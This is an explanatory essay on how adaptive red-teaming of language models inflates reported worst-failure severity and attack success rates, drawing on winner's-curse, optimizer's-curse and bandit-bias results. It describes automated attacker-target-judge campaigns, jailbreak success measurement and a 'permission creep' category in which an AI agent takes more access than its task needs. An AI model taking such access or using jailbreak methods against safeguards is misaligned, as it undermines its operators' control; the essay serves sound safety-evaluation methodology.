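# The winner's curse in adaptive red-teaming: are the worst failures reported as worse than they are, and can bandit statistics correct them?

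## Adaptive red-teaming and what a severity figure measures

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security later adopted it. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a language model, and the faults are harmful, false or forbidden outputs. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six such exercises, most of them at AI companies, and found little agreement on method. Some organisations ran a single round of attacks. Others used the first results to decide which risks to investigate next, and some testers with little time kept returning to the risk area where harmful output was easiest to produce. A red-teaming campaign is adaptive when testers use earlier results to choose what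 to try next.

Red-teaming campaigns tend to report the worst failures they found, with numbers. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reported 47 vulnerabilities in one open model, 21 of them high-severity. Such figures come from a search for high scores. If chance affects the scores at all, the search will tend to pick out those that chance has raised, and the worst failure will look worse than it is. Statisticians have studied this problem in bandits, as economists have in auctions. Little published work applies it to red-teaming, so for now the argument has to rely on results from those fields.

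### One campaign, round by round

A campaign has a target (the model under test), an attacker (the person or model that writes the probes) and a judge (the person or model that scores the responses). *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Microsoft Research in which language models play all three parts. CART sorts possible failures into twelve risk categories, including hallucination, susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) and "permission creep", where an AI agent takes more access than its task needs.

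Each round begins with a record of how many probes each category has had and how many made the target fail. The program picks a category and a general strategy, sometimes with a case from a public benchmark as a starting point. The attacker is shown recent results and told to vary the wording, setting or format, then writes a new probe. The target answers once. The judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure and rates its severity, its blast radius (how far the damage would spread), its reproducibility and the judge's own confidence. The program combines the four ratings into a risk score out of 5, with weights of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, and gives 0 to any answer that passes. It then saves everything and starts the next round. The reproducibility rating is the judge's opinion after reading one answer, and the loop does not rerun the probe to check it.

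CART chooses the category by Thompson sampling. For a category with $n$ tests and $f$ failures, the program draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters $f+1$ and $n-f+1$, and the category with the highest draw gets the next probe. For a category with one test and no failure, the draws average 1/3. If a second test produces a failure, the average rises to 1/2, so a single failure makes the category more likely to be probed again. A category with few tests is also still chosen sometimes because its draws vary widely.

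In a 99-round run against a strong chat model, the first 12 rounds covered every category and all scored 0. The first failure came in round 13, in cascading hallucination, where a model builds further reasoning on an earlier falsehood. Of the remaining 87 probes, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories, and the top score rose to 4.37.

That 67% reflects where the campaign searched. Zhang and colleagues warn repeatedly that the share of tests per category is "not an estimate of real-world prevalence", and they apply the same caveat to the failure rates. The search strongly affects the measured failure rate. They ran 49 campaigns against one target, Kimi K2.6, pairing each of seven attacker models with each of seven judge models. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%, compared with at most 5.5% when they replayed stock prompts unchanged.

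They also checked whether the rate settles down as a campaign grows. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the average over the seven judges moved only from 57.73% at 225 cases to 57.83% at 285, which they take as evidence of a stable estimate. The average is stable, but each campaign's rate measures how often one attacker succeeds according to one judge, and the seven campaigns levelled off at rates from 27.7% to 77% depending on the judge. They also ran each pairing of attacker and judge only once and gave no confidence intervals, so we can't tell how much a second run would have differed from the first.

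### Bandits, auctions and the optimizer's curse

CART's choice among categories is a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a sampler repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Each choice, or pull, returns one noisy reward from the chosen arm. To collect as much reward as possible, the sampler has to divide its pulls between arms that have given high rewards and arms it has hardly tried. The simplest rule, ε-greedy, pulls the arm with the highest observed average most of the time and a random arm otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's observed average and pulls the arm with the highest total. The usual measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. An algorithm can have very low regret while its estimates for most of the arms remain poor.

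*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) treats red-teaming explicitly as a bandit problem. Its ten arms are styles of attack, such as role play, slang or historical scenarios, each with its own specially trained version of the attacker. A pull is one prompt in the chosen style, and the payoff is a safety classifier's verdict on the target's reply. The paper also interprets the split of pulls across styles as a diagnosis of the target's weak points, but its own results give reason to doubt this. ε-greedy and UCB favoured different styles on three of the four targets tested. Against GPT-4o, ε-greedy used slang for 45.8% of its pulls, while UCB used it for 7.3% and favoured historical scenarios. Luck in the first few pulls could explain the gap, since ε-greedy tends to stay with whatever worked early, but so could several styles working about equally well on the target. The published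 shares are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but under either one they depend on the algorithm as well as the target model.

AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, traces the term "winner's curse" to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned such poor returns. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, considers several firms bidding for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, with experts whose estimates are right on average. The firm with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so the winning estimate tends to be too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) derived this result from a formal model and found that it holds much more generally. In the harsher version of the curse, the winner pays more than the tract is worth; in the milder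 one, the tract is only worth less than the winner estimated. Only the milder version has a counterpart in red-teaming, where nobody pays a bid. The engineers suggested that a bidder should worry more after beating fifty rivals than after beating two or three. The curse can occur even when estimates are too low on average. When Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars worth $8 to business students, the students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Similarly, a campaign's top score could still be too high even if the judge scores failures too low on average.

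*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves that a similar error arises without an auction. A lone decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This holds even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option whose value is overestimated is more likely to come top. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse have a similar mathematical structure. He adds that the choice itself may be sound, and that the mistake is to take the estimate at face value afterwards. Similarly, a red-teaming campaign can reasonably follow its highest scores, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as if it were a fresh measurement. The size of the error depends on the noise in the scores and on the number of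 candidates, which are the prompts or scenarios suspected of causing failures.

### Five readings of "9 out of 10"

Before anyone can say that a severity figure is inflated, they have to say what it is a figure for. Take the sentence "the worst failure scored 9 out of 10" and an invented case behind it. A campaign tries a prompt once, the target complies, and the judge gives the answer a 9. Unknown to the campaign, the target would refuse the same prompt in 19 runs out of 20, and the judge would give each refusal a 1. The sentence could then refer to any of these:

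1. The score of one response. This is 9, and it is a fact about a single transcript.
2. The candidate's true severity, meaning the average score it would get over unlimited fresh runs with an error-free judge. This is 1.4, if the judge's numbers are right.
3. How often the candidate fails, which is 5% of the time.
4. The severity of the worst failure that exists. This might be a 10, behind a prompt that nobody tried.
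5. The harm to expect in deployment, which depends on how many users send something like this prompt and what they do with the answer. If one conversation in a million contains it, the bad answer turns up once in 20 million conversations.

So the same 9 is far above the reported failure's true severity but below the severity of the worst failure that exists.

The first reading, that the failure is possible, needs hardly any statistics. A person only has to read the transcript and confirm that the answer is as bad as the judge scored it, whether the campaign found it on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and distinguish it from measurement. For some harms, an existence proof is all a developer needs to act. The winner's curse affects claims that go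 beyond the transcript. It directly biases estimates of true severity and the failure rate, and therefore any forecast of harm in deployment that relies on them. Claims about the worst failure in existence have the further problem that the campaign may never have come near it.

Failure frequency is ambiguous even before selection enters. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the most common statistic, the attack success rate, measures different things in different publications. Some rates are the share of prompts for which a single response succeeds, and others are the share for which at least one of many responses does. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and $K$ at 392, the number of tries per prompt in one of the studies they criticise, that chance is 98%. They also sampled 50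 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 160 stock prompts, with no jailbreak and a high randomness setting, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, with a different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. In Red-Bandit, the UCB attacker's success rate on GPT-4o is 29.8% with one attempt per request and 93.3% with ten. Both rates are correct, but a reader who mistakes the ten-attempt rate for the one-attempt rate will think the model fails about three times as often as it does.

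True severity is itself ambiguous, because an average over all runs combines how often a candidate fails with how bad its failures are. CART scores every passing answer 0, so its average risk score equals the failure rate times the average score of the failures. Failure rate and average risk can therefore rank models differently. On one set of benchmark cases, Grok 4.3 failed more often than Kimi K2.6, but Kimi K2.6 had the higher average risk.

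### Luck from the target and luck from the judge

A score can be lucky only if it could have come out differently, and there are two main reasons it could. The first is that the target model's answers vary. A language model normally picks each piece of text at random from weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a compliant answer the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of sampling settings on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 answers per prompt under each of 49 settings. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts changed a good deal. As temperature rose, many became less likely to succeed, while more went from almost never succeeding to succeeding occasionally. A large search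 is liable to catch prompts of this last kind on a lucky run.

The judge model is the other source. It may score the same answer differently on a second reading, and two judges may disagree. When six other models reviewed 282 judgments from one CART run, they agreed with the pass-or-fail verdict in 98.9% of reviews. They agreed somewhat less closely with the explanations and graded scores, and a severity figure is based on the graded scores. Some of a judge's errors also recur on every run, so averaging does not remove them.

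A single severity score is the sum of the true severity, the target's deviation on that run and the judge's error. The campaign records only this sum, so choosing the candidate with the highest score selects for luck in the target's response and in the judge's scoring as well as for real severity, and one score cannot show how much each contributed. The formula that Wei and colleagues' search maximises has no term for luck and treats the target as a function that turns each prompt into one fixed response. Their procedure does, however, include repeated runs to verify findings before the final report. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, use a bandit to search more than 8 trillion possible instructions to the attacker, and their program blocks an instruction from further use as soon as it has succeeded. This makes sense if the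 aim is a varied collection of attacks, but it leaves each successful instruction with one recorded success and no second measurement to compare it with.

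## How reporting the worst-scoring failure inflates its score

Suppose a red team lists 100 candidates in advance, runs each one once and reports the candidate with the highest severity score. This campaign isn't adaptive, but the optimizer's curse still applies, so the reported score will be too high on average.

### Equally severe candidates

The arithmetic is simplest when all $K$ candidates have the same true severity, so that only luck separates them. Suppose each score is the true severity plus an error, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The top score then exceeds the truth by the largest of the $K$ errors. The chance that any one error exceeds a size $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. The luckiest of $K$ candidates should have something like one-in-$K$ luck, so we can set this chance equal to $1/K$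 and solve for $t$, using natural logarithms:

$$t \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$$

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the largest of the $K$ errors averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$. For any positive number $\delta$, the largest error is at most $\frac{1}{\delta}\log\sum_i e^{\delta X_i}$, where the $X_i$ are the errors. Averaging this, and using Jensen's inequality to move the average inside the logarithm, gives a bound of $\frac{\log K}{\delta}+\frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2}$. Setting $\delta=\sqrt{2\log K}/\sigma$ minimizes this bound and gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$. The proof does not require the errors to be independent.

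As an estimate, though, the formula is too high for campaigns of ordinary size. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random graphs, gives the next term to subtract when errors are independent, $(\log\log K+\log 4\pi-2\gamma)/\sqrt{8\log K}$, where $\gamma$ is about 0.577. For 100 candidates, this lowers the estimate from 3.03 standard deviations to 2.56, close to the exact value of 2.51.

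| Candidates | $\sqrt{2\log K}$ | Exact average of the largest error, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.35 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.85 |

If all 100 candidates have a true severity of 3 and $\sigma$ is 2, the top score averages 8.0, and 5.0 points of that are luck. Even four candidates inflate the top score by 2.1 points, while going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds only another 2.7.

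Repeating runs reduces the inflation more than shortening the list does. If the campaign runs each candidate $n$ times and averages the scores, the standard deviation of the error falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that, for normal errors, the inflation falls in the same proportion. Cutting the list from 100 candidates to 16 reduces the inflation from 5.0 points to 3.5. Keeping all 100 and running each four times reduces it to 2.5.

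### Candidates that really differ

Real candidates differ in true severity, so the top scorer partly deserves its place. Suppose the true severities are also normal, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences is

$$h=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

This is the shrinkage factor. For a candidate with score $x$, the best estimate of its true severity is $m+h(x-m)$, which keeps a share $h$ of its lead over the average and discards the rest as luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same rule for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. They note that animal breeders have long used it as the breeder's equation, which says that the offspring of the best animals in a herd keep only the heritable share of their parents' advantage. The top score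 overstates its candidate's true severity by an average of $(1-h)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, where $\kappa_K$ is the exact value from the table above.

Suppose 100 candidates have true severities with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and each is run once with noise of standard deviation 2. The scores have variance 1 + 4 = 5, so their standard deviation is 2.24, and the top score averages 3 + 2.51 × 2.24, or about 8.6. The shrinkage factor is 1/5, so on average only a fifth of the top score's 5.6-point lead over the mean is real, and that candidate's true severity is about 4.1. With 16 runs each, the noise in the averages has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the shrinkage factor rises to 0.8.

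| Average over many such campaigns | One run per candidate | 16 runs per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Top score | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| True severity of the top scorer | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| True severity of the worst candidate on the list | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The more careful campaign finds a worse failure but reports a much lower score for it. Anyone comparing the two reports by their headline scores would wrongly conclude that the other campaign found the worse failure.

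The size of the error also depends on the claim. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes two errors in the winning estimate, one relative to the winner's own true value and the other relative to the best true value available. In the single-run campaign, "this failure has severity 8.6" is too high by 4.5 points, while "the worst failure on our list has severity 8.6" is too high by 3.1. The errors differ because the top-scoring candidate is often not the worst one. Language-model leaderboards have a similar problem. On data calibrated to one public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0–58% of the time, depending on the task.

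Both gaps shrink as the candidates' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculated how far the winner's score exceeds its true value, on average, for three options with noise of standard deviation 1. The excess is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when neighbouring true values lie one unit apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. At that last spacing, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time. (A simulation error in the 2006 article had made the excess shrink much faster.) De la Pena and colleagues prove that unequal true values can never widen the gap between the top score and the best true value. The gap between the top score and the winner's own true value has the same upper limit, because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error on the list. A tester who knows the noise but not the spread of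 true severities can therefore use the equal-severity figure, here 5.0 points, as an upper limit on the average inflation.

The 16-run campaign uses 1,600 runs to test 100 candidates 16 times each. If it instead tested 1,600 different candidates once each, the top scorer's true severity would average about 4.5 rather than 5.2, and its score would average about 10.5.

### Bounded scales and rare failures

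A score of 10.5 is impossible on a ten-point scale, so the normal model fails there. In the example above, it also puts about 19% of single scores below 1, the lowest possible score. A bounded scale limits how much noise can inflate a score, so a candidate with a true severity of 9.5 can gain at most half a point.

A normal model can greatly overestimate this inflation when true scores are close to the maximum. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested three groups of eight image and medical classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, giving each classifier its own eight items. A normal model predicted that the top score would be too high by 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points. It was actually too high by 2.1 to 2.4 points, because a classifier that is more than 95% accurate can't score more than 5 points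 above its true accuracy.

Red-teaming candidates tend to sit at the other end of the scale, because a well-defended target refuses most probes. Most scores are near the minimum, and a rare failure scores far higher. Suppose all 100 candidates are like the invented prompt from earlier, which scores a 9 in one run out of 20 and a 1 otherwise, for a true severity of 1.4. If the campaign runs each candidate once, at least one will score a 9 in 99.4% of campaigns, so the top score averages just under 9 and overstates the true severity by about 7.5 points. The normal formula, applied to a single score's standard deviation of 1.74, predicts an inflation of only 4.4 points. With 16 runs per candidate, the highest average is still about 2.8, twice the true severity.

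Viakhirev and colleagues also found that the normal model predicted too little inflation in 24 of 444 settings, mostly where pass rates were extreme. They also prove an upper bound on inflation that assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. For 100 candidates with independent errors of equal variance, the bound is about 7.0 standard deviations, compared with an inflation of 2.5 for normal errors. Rare-jump noise comes closest to the bound, so red-teamers have reason not to rely on the normal figure when each candidate has been run only once or twice.

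The shrinkage factor has a similar weakness. It assumes that true severities are normally distributed, but a campaign might instead face many mild candidates and a few terrible ones. If 96 candidates have a true severity of 2.8 and four have 7.9, the mean is still 3 and the standard deviation still 1, so with noise of standard deviation 2 the formula still turns a score of 8.6 into 4.1. That shrinks the score too much, because a score that high is more likely to come from one of the four bad candidates than from a mild one, and the correct estimate is about 6.5. The formula shrinks a score of 6 slightly too little, giving 3.6 when the correct estimate is about 3.2.

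Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes for genetic studies, handles such cases as long as the noise is normal. With noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate for a score $z$ is $z+\frac{d}{dz}\log p(z)$, where $p$ is the distribution of all the scores. The correction is large where scores thin out quickly as $z$ rises, because the slope of $\log p$ is steeply negative there, and small where there is a second cluster of high scores. The user has to estimate $p$ from the scores, and few of them fall in the tail, where the worst failures are.

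### What prompt selection shows

The closest measurements on language models come from prompt selection. A developer writes many prompts for an ordinary task, tries them on test items with known answers and keeps the most accurate one. As in red-teaming, the developer picks the top score from a noisy list and then reports it, although prompt selection has no attacker or severity scale and the developer wants the best prompt rather than the worst.

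*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint, measured the effect on three text-classification tasks with two small models, using up to 100 prompts and between 20 and 200 test items. The winner's accuracy on the test items exceeded its true accuracy, and the excess grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of items. Both patterns match the arithmetic above. The largest bias was 8.8 percentage points, with 100 prompts and 100 items on a task called Subj.

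Hu and Tang measured the shrinkage itself. In nine settings they compared each group's best-scoring rewrite with the group average, first on the items used to choose it and then on other items. With 16 items to choose on, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real. The normal formula missed this share by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of effects. It erred towards trusting the scores too much where a few rewrites were disastrous, probably because disasters widen the overall spread without helping to tell the good rewrites apart. In the example with four terrible candidates the outliers lie on the side being searched, so the formula errs the other way. (They also followed selection over many generations of rewrites, where this simple model no longer applies.)

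In these studies, correlation between candidates' errors can greatly reduce the inflation. If every prompt is tested on the same items, an easy batch of items raises all their scores together. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) splits equally correlated normal errors into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. The shared part moves every score by the same amount and averages zero, so only the individual part inflates the maximum. With a correlation of 0.75 between errors, the inflation is half what it would be if they were independent.

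Viakhirev and colleagues tested this with eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model and a budget of 64 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the top score exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.09 points. When each answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.87 points. Cutting the number of questions per configuration from 64 to eight makes the noise about 2.8 times as large. Most of the remaining difference arises because the configurations no longer share questions, so one can outscore the others by drawing an easier set.

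The August preprint estimates that its pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. It says correlation raises the bias above the independent case, but its numbers imply the opposite, since three independent draws inflate a maximum far less than a hundred do. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent also overshot so badly that it did worse than no correction. The effective count is also hard to reconcile with the largest bias, 0.088. An average over 100 right-or-wrong items has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so that bias is at least 1.76 standard deviations, and independent normal scores would need about 16 candidates to produce it. The direction these numbers imply looks sound to me only if the effective count is treated as a rough estimate.

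The preprint's breakdown by origin bears more directly on automated red-teaming, where a language model often writes the probes. Prompts written by a language model were much less varied than the others. A hundred of them would count as roughly 2 to 4 independent draws, against 14 to 24 for handwritten prompts or for paraphrases and mutations. In red-teaming, such similarity usually would not bring the same relief from inflation, because the target responds randomly to each probe, so even near-identical probes have mostly separate luck. They share their true severity, which leaves less real variation for the search to find, lowers the shrinkage factor and makes luck a larger part of the top scorer's lead. Shared luck does arise when a campaign tries several attack templates on one list of harmful requests, because easy requests raise every template's success rate. These effects on inflation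 are inferred from how the scores arise, and nobody appears to have measured them on a red-teaming campaign.

### Success rates that count the best of many attempts

Campaigns that report an attack success rate face a related problem. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B. The original study concluded that Generation Exploitation, which succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, was more effective than Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG spent 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to the request, then drew a single response.

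The 89% is therefore roughly a best-of-392 success rate, while the 31% is the rate for a single attempt. A larger sample would make both percentages more precise but not comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to setting two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. They suggest a fairer test that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

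Drawing another 392 responses per request should give about 89% again, so that figure is not a case of the winner's curse. The winner's curse arises when a study tries many attack templates on the same requests and reports the highest success rate among them. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this rate from the one the chosen template achieves on new requests. If 100 templates each have a true success rate of 30%, and their results are independent, the highest observed rate on 100 requests will average about 42%. On new requests, the template that achieved it will average 30%.

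A reader also can't convert a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate without knowing how success varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose two targets each fail on 10% of single attempts. On one, every prompt succeeds a tenth of the time, so after 50 attempts 99.5% of prompts have succeeded at least once. On the other, one prompt in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, so the rate after 50 attempts is still 10%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming as measurement, covers an intermediate case in which the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of prompts that have never succeeded after $K$ attempts then eventually shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\alpha}$. When many prompts are close to impossible, $\alpha$ is small and the rate climbs slowly. The chapter recommends reporting the distribution of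 success probabilities across prompts, from which readers can work out the rate for any number of attempts.

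## How pursuing, stopping and choosing bias the estimate in different directions

In the arithmetic so far, every candidate got the same number of runs. An adaptive campaign uses its early scores to decide which candidate to run again and when to stop, and both decisions bias the averages. Pursuing high scorers makes a typical candidate's average too low, while stopping on a severe response makes it too high. The proofs are about bandits, where an arm corresponds to a candidate that the campaign can rerun unchanged and a high payoff corresponds to a severe response.

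### Pursuit makes the typical candidate look milder

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, studied samplers that give more pulls to arms that have paid well. They fixed one arm $k$ and one number of rounds $T$ in advance and proved that the arm's observed average is, in expectation, no higher than its true average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar X_T^{(k)}\right]\le \mu_k$$

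The two sides are equal only if the number of pulls the arm gets does not depend on its own results.

The bias arises because the sampler returns to an arm whose first payoffs were lucky but moves on from one whose first payoffs were unlucky. New payoffs bring the lucky arm's average down towards the truth, while the unlucky arm's average stays too low.

The proof needs two conditions. The first, Exploit, says that if the sampler would pull arm $k$ next, it must also do so if arm $k$'s average were higher, with the other arms' results, the number of times arm $k$ has been pulled and any random numbers the sampler uses all unchanged. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, says that when the sampler doesn't pull arm $k$, that arm's results must not affect which other arm it pulls. Exploit alone is enough when there are only two arms. The ε-greedy and UCB rules meet both conditions,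 and so does Thompson sampling in its common forms. A red team that invents new probes as it goes may not meet them.

A small example shows the bias. Two candidates each have a 50% chance of failing each run, and a failure scores 1 while a pass scores 0. The campaign runs each candidate once, then gives a third run to whichever has the higher score, or to candidate 1 if they are tied. The four possible pairs of first results are equally likely, and the table averages over the two possible results of the third run.

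| First results (candidates 1, 2) | Third run goes to | Candidate 1's final average | Candidate 2's final average | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Each candidate's average is too low by 0.0625. For candidate 1, an early failure always leads to another run, which lowers its average from 1 to 0.75. An early pass leads to another run only if candidate 2 also passed; otherwise candidate 1 keeps its score of 0.

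For true failure rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, Nie and colleagues give the biases in this three-run design as $-\frac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$ for candidate 1 and $-\frac12\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$ for candidate 2. When failures are rare, the bias can be large relative to the estimate. If both candidates fail 5% of the time, candidate 2's observed rate averages only 2.7%, because it gets a second run only if it has failed and candidate 1 has passed, and it will probably pass that run. Candidate 1, which gets the third run whenever the two are tied, averages 4.9%.

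More testing does not always remove this bias. Nie and colleagues simulated two arms whose payoffs had a standard deviation of 1, using a greedy sampler that always pulls the arm with the highest average so far. The averages were 0.29 too low after 8 pulls and still 0.2 too low after 1,000, because a greedy sampler may never return to an arm whose early payoffs were low. With ε-greedy, occasional random pulls remove almost all of the bias in long runs.

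### The top scorer is still overestimated

An adaptive campaign can still overstate its worst finding, because the theorem is about an arm picked in advance, whereas a campaign reports whichever candidate has the highest average. In the example, the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 0.6875, which is 0.1875 too high. If the campaign had stopped after two runs, the expected value would have been 0.75, or 0.25 too high, so the third run removes only a quarter of the inflation.

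Both biases can exist in the same data because the leader changes from one campaign to the next, and the averages that luck has raised are the most likely to be at the top. Nie and colleagues point out that the leading arm's average is probably too high in any given run, even though each arm's average is too low on average across runs. In their simulations of five arms over 100 rounds under four common algorithms, all five averages were too low in only 5–8% of runs, and the most common result was three too low and two not.

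Part of the remaining inflation comes from candidates that the campaign never reran. When both candidates fail at first, candidate 1 gets the third run. If that run passes, candidate 2 ranks first with a score of 1 from a single run. If the campaign instead always reported the candidate it had pursued, the excess would fall from 0.1875 to 0.125.

This matters much more with a long list. In the earlier example of 100 equally severe candidates, the top score after one run each averages 8.0, against a true severity of 3. Nine more runs of that candidate bring its ten-run average down to about 3.5, so it no longer leads. The candidate with the second-highest first score, which averages about 7.3, now heads the table after only one run. A greedy campaign would pursue that candidate next and continue down the list. If the budget runs out before the campaign has rerun all the high scorers, a candidate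 with a lucky first score and no reruns will head the table.

### Stopping at the first failure

Testers also decide when to give up on a candidate or declare it a success. Suppose a red team retries one candidate until its first failure, on try $N$, and reports a failure rate of $1/N$. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use this case to show that stopping alone can inflate an estimate. If the true rate is $\mu$, the first failure comes on try $n$ with probability $\mu(1-\mu)^{n-1}$, so the reported rate averages

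$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\right]=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\mu(1-\mu)^{n-1}}{n}=\frac{\mu\log(1/\mu)}{1-\mu}$$

| True failure rate | Average reported rate | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 26% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 6.9 |

The relative error is larger for rarer failures. At a true rate of 10%, one candidate in ten fails on its first try, and the team reports a rate of 100% for it. Those candidates alone contribute 10 percentage points to the average reported rate.

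Pooling the results avoids this problem. Suppose a team retries 1,000 such candidates, each with a true failure rate of 10%, until each has failed once. This will take about 10,000 tries, and 1,000 failures in 10,000 tries is a rate of 10%. The error comes from calculating a separate rate for each candidate, because a candidate that fails early gets a very high rate from very few tries.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the bias. Let $N_k$ be the number of pulls that arm $k$ has had when the experiment stops, and $\hat\mu_k$ its observed average. Shin and colleagues prove that its total payoff, $\hat\mu_kN_k$, has expectation $\mu_k\mathbb{E}[N_k]$, however the sampler chooses its pulls and its stopping time, provided the expected number of pulls is finite. The expectation of a product is the product of the expectations plus the covariance, so

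$$\mu_k\,\mathbb{E}[N_k]=\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k]\,\mathbb{E}[N_k]+\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k,N_k)$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k]-\mu_k=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu_k,N_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]}$$

Under pursuit, an arm with a high average gets more pulls, so the covariance between its average and its number of pulls is positive and the estimate is too low. In the two-candidate example, candidate 1 gets 1.75 runs on average and the covariance is 0.109, which gives the bias of −0.0625. When a team stops at the first failure, the average is higher when there are fewer tries, so the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. The formula applies to an arm picked in advance, not to one picked for its results.

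A team might instead test a candidate until its average severity passes some limit. The average at that point is too high in expectation, even if the limit changes from run to run, as long as the team set it in advance and is sure to reach it eventually. The size of this bias depends on how much evidence the rule requires. Shin and colleagues cite a classical result for a total score that moves like a continuous random walk. Suppose the team stops once the total is $b$ points above the expected total for a candidate of some reference severity, and the reference is no higher than the true severity. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average severity at stopping is too high by $\sigma^2/b$ on average. With $\sigma$ at 2 points, the bias is 0.4 points when $b$ is 10 and 0.04 when $b$ is 100.

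Comparisons between models have the same problem. A developer might run probes alternately on the old and new versions of a model and stop once the new version looks clearly safer. The old version's measured failure rate will then tend to be too high and the new version's too low, so the developer overstates the improvement.

### Combining the three decisions

Shin and colleagues bring these cases under a single theorem. They imagine a table, filled in before the experiment, that holds the payoff each arm would give on its first pull, its second pull and so on. They then raise one entry in arm $k$'s column, leave everything else alone and see what changes:

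- Sampling is optimistic if, by any given time, arm $k$ has had at least as many pulls as before.
- Stopping is optimistic if the experiment ends no later than before.
- Choosing is optimistic if the analyst still reports arm $k$ whenever they would have reported it before.

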